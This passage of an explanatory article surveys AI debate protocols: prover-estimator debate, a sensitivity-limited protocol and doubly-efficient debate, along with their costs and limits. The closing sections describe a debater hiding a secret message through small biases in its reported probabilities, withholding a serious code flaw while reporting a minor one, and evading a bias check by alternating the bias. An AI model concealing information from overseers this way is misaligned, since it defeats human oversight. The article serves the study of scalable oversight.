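When people might disagree about a step, Alice instead states the probability that a human would say yes. Copies of both debaters each supply a random number, and the sum decides which outcome the computation uses, so neither side can control the draw. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and estimates a 75 percent chance that raters will find a particular study flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

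This version requires that if every human probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 reliable judgements are "yes", K is about 1,000. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, so in this case nothing is saved compared with checking everything. The constants in the proof are also so large that even when K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the required work grows and is not a practical procedure.

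All of these results assume that Bob has the same input as Alice. If only Alice has read the network settings and she misreports them, Bob can repeat every calculation without finding the error or knowing where the judge should look. If only Bob knows a fact that would change the verdict, the protocol has no step for asking him about it.

### When neither debater can find the false step

Bob may also fail to find a mistake because the search is too hard. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find which range contains a factor. Debate theorists call this an obfuscated argument.

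*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses the problem by asking Bob for probabilities instead of the location of the mistake:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability of "yes". Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low.
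3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. Alice gains if these move the implied probability of the main claim in the direction she named, and loses if they move it the other way.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge. The human's judgement then replaces Bob's next estimate.

For the false claim about the prime, Bob can say that each range has a 1 percent chance of containing the factor. He is then probably off by only one percentage point on whichever range Alice picks, so she earns almost nothing. The paper proves that, in general, Bob can use computation comparable to Alice's to find estimates that she cannot tell from the truth.

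An honest Alice also needs a condition called stability. It requires that if each subclaim has at most a small probability of being wrong, the main answer's probability of being wrong is at most ρ times that bound. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition after three authors found an error in the main theorem. Without stability, the protocol still resists false arguments on average, but it may also reject true ones.

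The guarantee again assumes a shared input. Suppose Alice has read both bits of the 60/40 pair and Bob has read neither. Bob honestly estimates a 48 percent chance that the bits differ and a 60 percent chance that each is 1. These estimates are consistent, so on average Alice earns nothing in step 3. When the judge looks at one of the bits, Alice earns a reward for knowing whether Bob's 60 percent was too high or too low, whatever her original answer was. Only the reward in step 1 depends on that answer, and it is highest if she always says that the bits match, so her private knowledge gives her no reason to answer correctly.

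### Limiting how much rests on each piece

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the conclusion is more sensitive to errors than an agreed limit, she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those on which more depends, and they continue with that one. A human checks the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

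In the earlier example of a claim that holds if most published papers support it, suppose Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these. If the argument has three such levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate, and a more than 99 percent chance of catching her at least once in 300 debates. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 checks.

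Honesty is also a stronger strategy here than in prover-estimator debate. It is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for every question, not just on average.

The sensitivity limit and ρ in the prover-estimator paper measure the same thing, and both are highest for questions in which every piece can flip the answer. One such question is whether *n* bits contain an odd number of 1s. If exactly one bit, chosen at random, is wrong, each bit has only a 1 in *n* chance of being wrong, but the answer is certainly wrong, so ρ is *n*. Both protocols allow such a question if the designer sets the limit that high, but Bob's random choice then catches a single lie only 1 time in *n*. Splitting the question differently doesn't help. For example, eight bits halved three times have a sensitivity of 2 at each level, so the total sensitivity is still 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

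Like feature debate, these protocols are better at exposing a flaw than at showing that there is none. Suppose a program is safe only if all 100 checks are in place. A true claim that it is safe has a sensitivity of 100, while a true claim that it is unsafe because one check is missing has a sensitivity of 1.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this requirement if human judgements can be queried only one at a time. To be right 90 percent of the time about whether 1,000 such judgements contain an odd number of 1s, Bob and the judge together need at least 800 of them. The judge in doubly-efficient debate can still check just one step, because Bob does the other checks himself. But when every judgement affects the answer, Bob needs access to nearly all of them.

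The 60/40 pair has a sensitivity of only 2, so random checking can replace some of Bob's missing knowledge. Suppose Alice has read both files, Bob has read neither, and the judge can open either. If Alice falsely says the bits differ, she must misstate one of them, and Bob, choosing at random, picks that one half the time. However, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim. If she has read only her own file, she must guess Bob's bit, and Bob has no duty to correct her.

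### A correct verdict with selectively chosen evidence

All of these protocols aim for a correct verdict, but debaters can usually choose which evidence to use to reach it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, even though nobody asked about the cause.

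The same freedom makes it possible to withhold evidence. A code reviewer who wants a serious flaw to remain can win the verdict "unsafe" by reporting only a minor one. The developers then fix the minor flaw and may believe the program is safe.

Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. Their debater has a hidden yes-or-no message, such as whether neglect caused the damage. It raises every probability it reports by a tiny amount if the message is yes and lowers it by the same amount if the message is no. With this small bias, a debater who should win 70 percent of the time against an honest opponent still wins between 68.8 and 71.3 percent of the time. The information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias, until the judge could work out the whole message. Larger biases reveal more per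 step, but the opponent can detect them and win.

With the constants in the proof, this guarantee covers only biases of at most 0.04 percentage points, and a bias that small takes several million steps to convey much information. The result therefore shows that the freedom exists, but not that it would matter in a short debate. The bridge example is more worrying in practice, because a debater that can choose whole facts can convey much more with each choice.

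The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge several consecutive steps together. The judge compares the debater's reported probabilities with human judgements over a window of recent steps and rejects the debater's case if the average error in one direction is too large. Random errors tend to cancel over a longer window, while a constant bias does not. The proof shows that an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time, and that one with a large enough constant bias wins less than 1 percent of the time.

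Detecting a bias of 0.04 percentage points requires a window of 256 steps and, according to the protocol's formulas, about 560 times as many human judgements as checking one step. A debater could also avoid detection by alternating the direction of its bias in a pattern the recipient knows. Holland and colleagues present the check as a limit on the strategy they studied, and do not claim that it prevents all hidden messages in a transcript.

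The check is even less useful against withholding, because it compares reported probabilities with human judgements of the same steps. If a reviewer never mentions the network settings, and no step of the agreed procedure covers them, the judge has nothing about them to compare.
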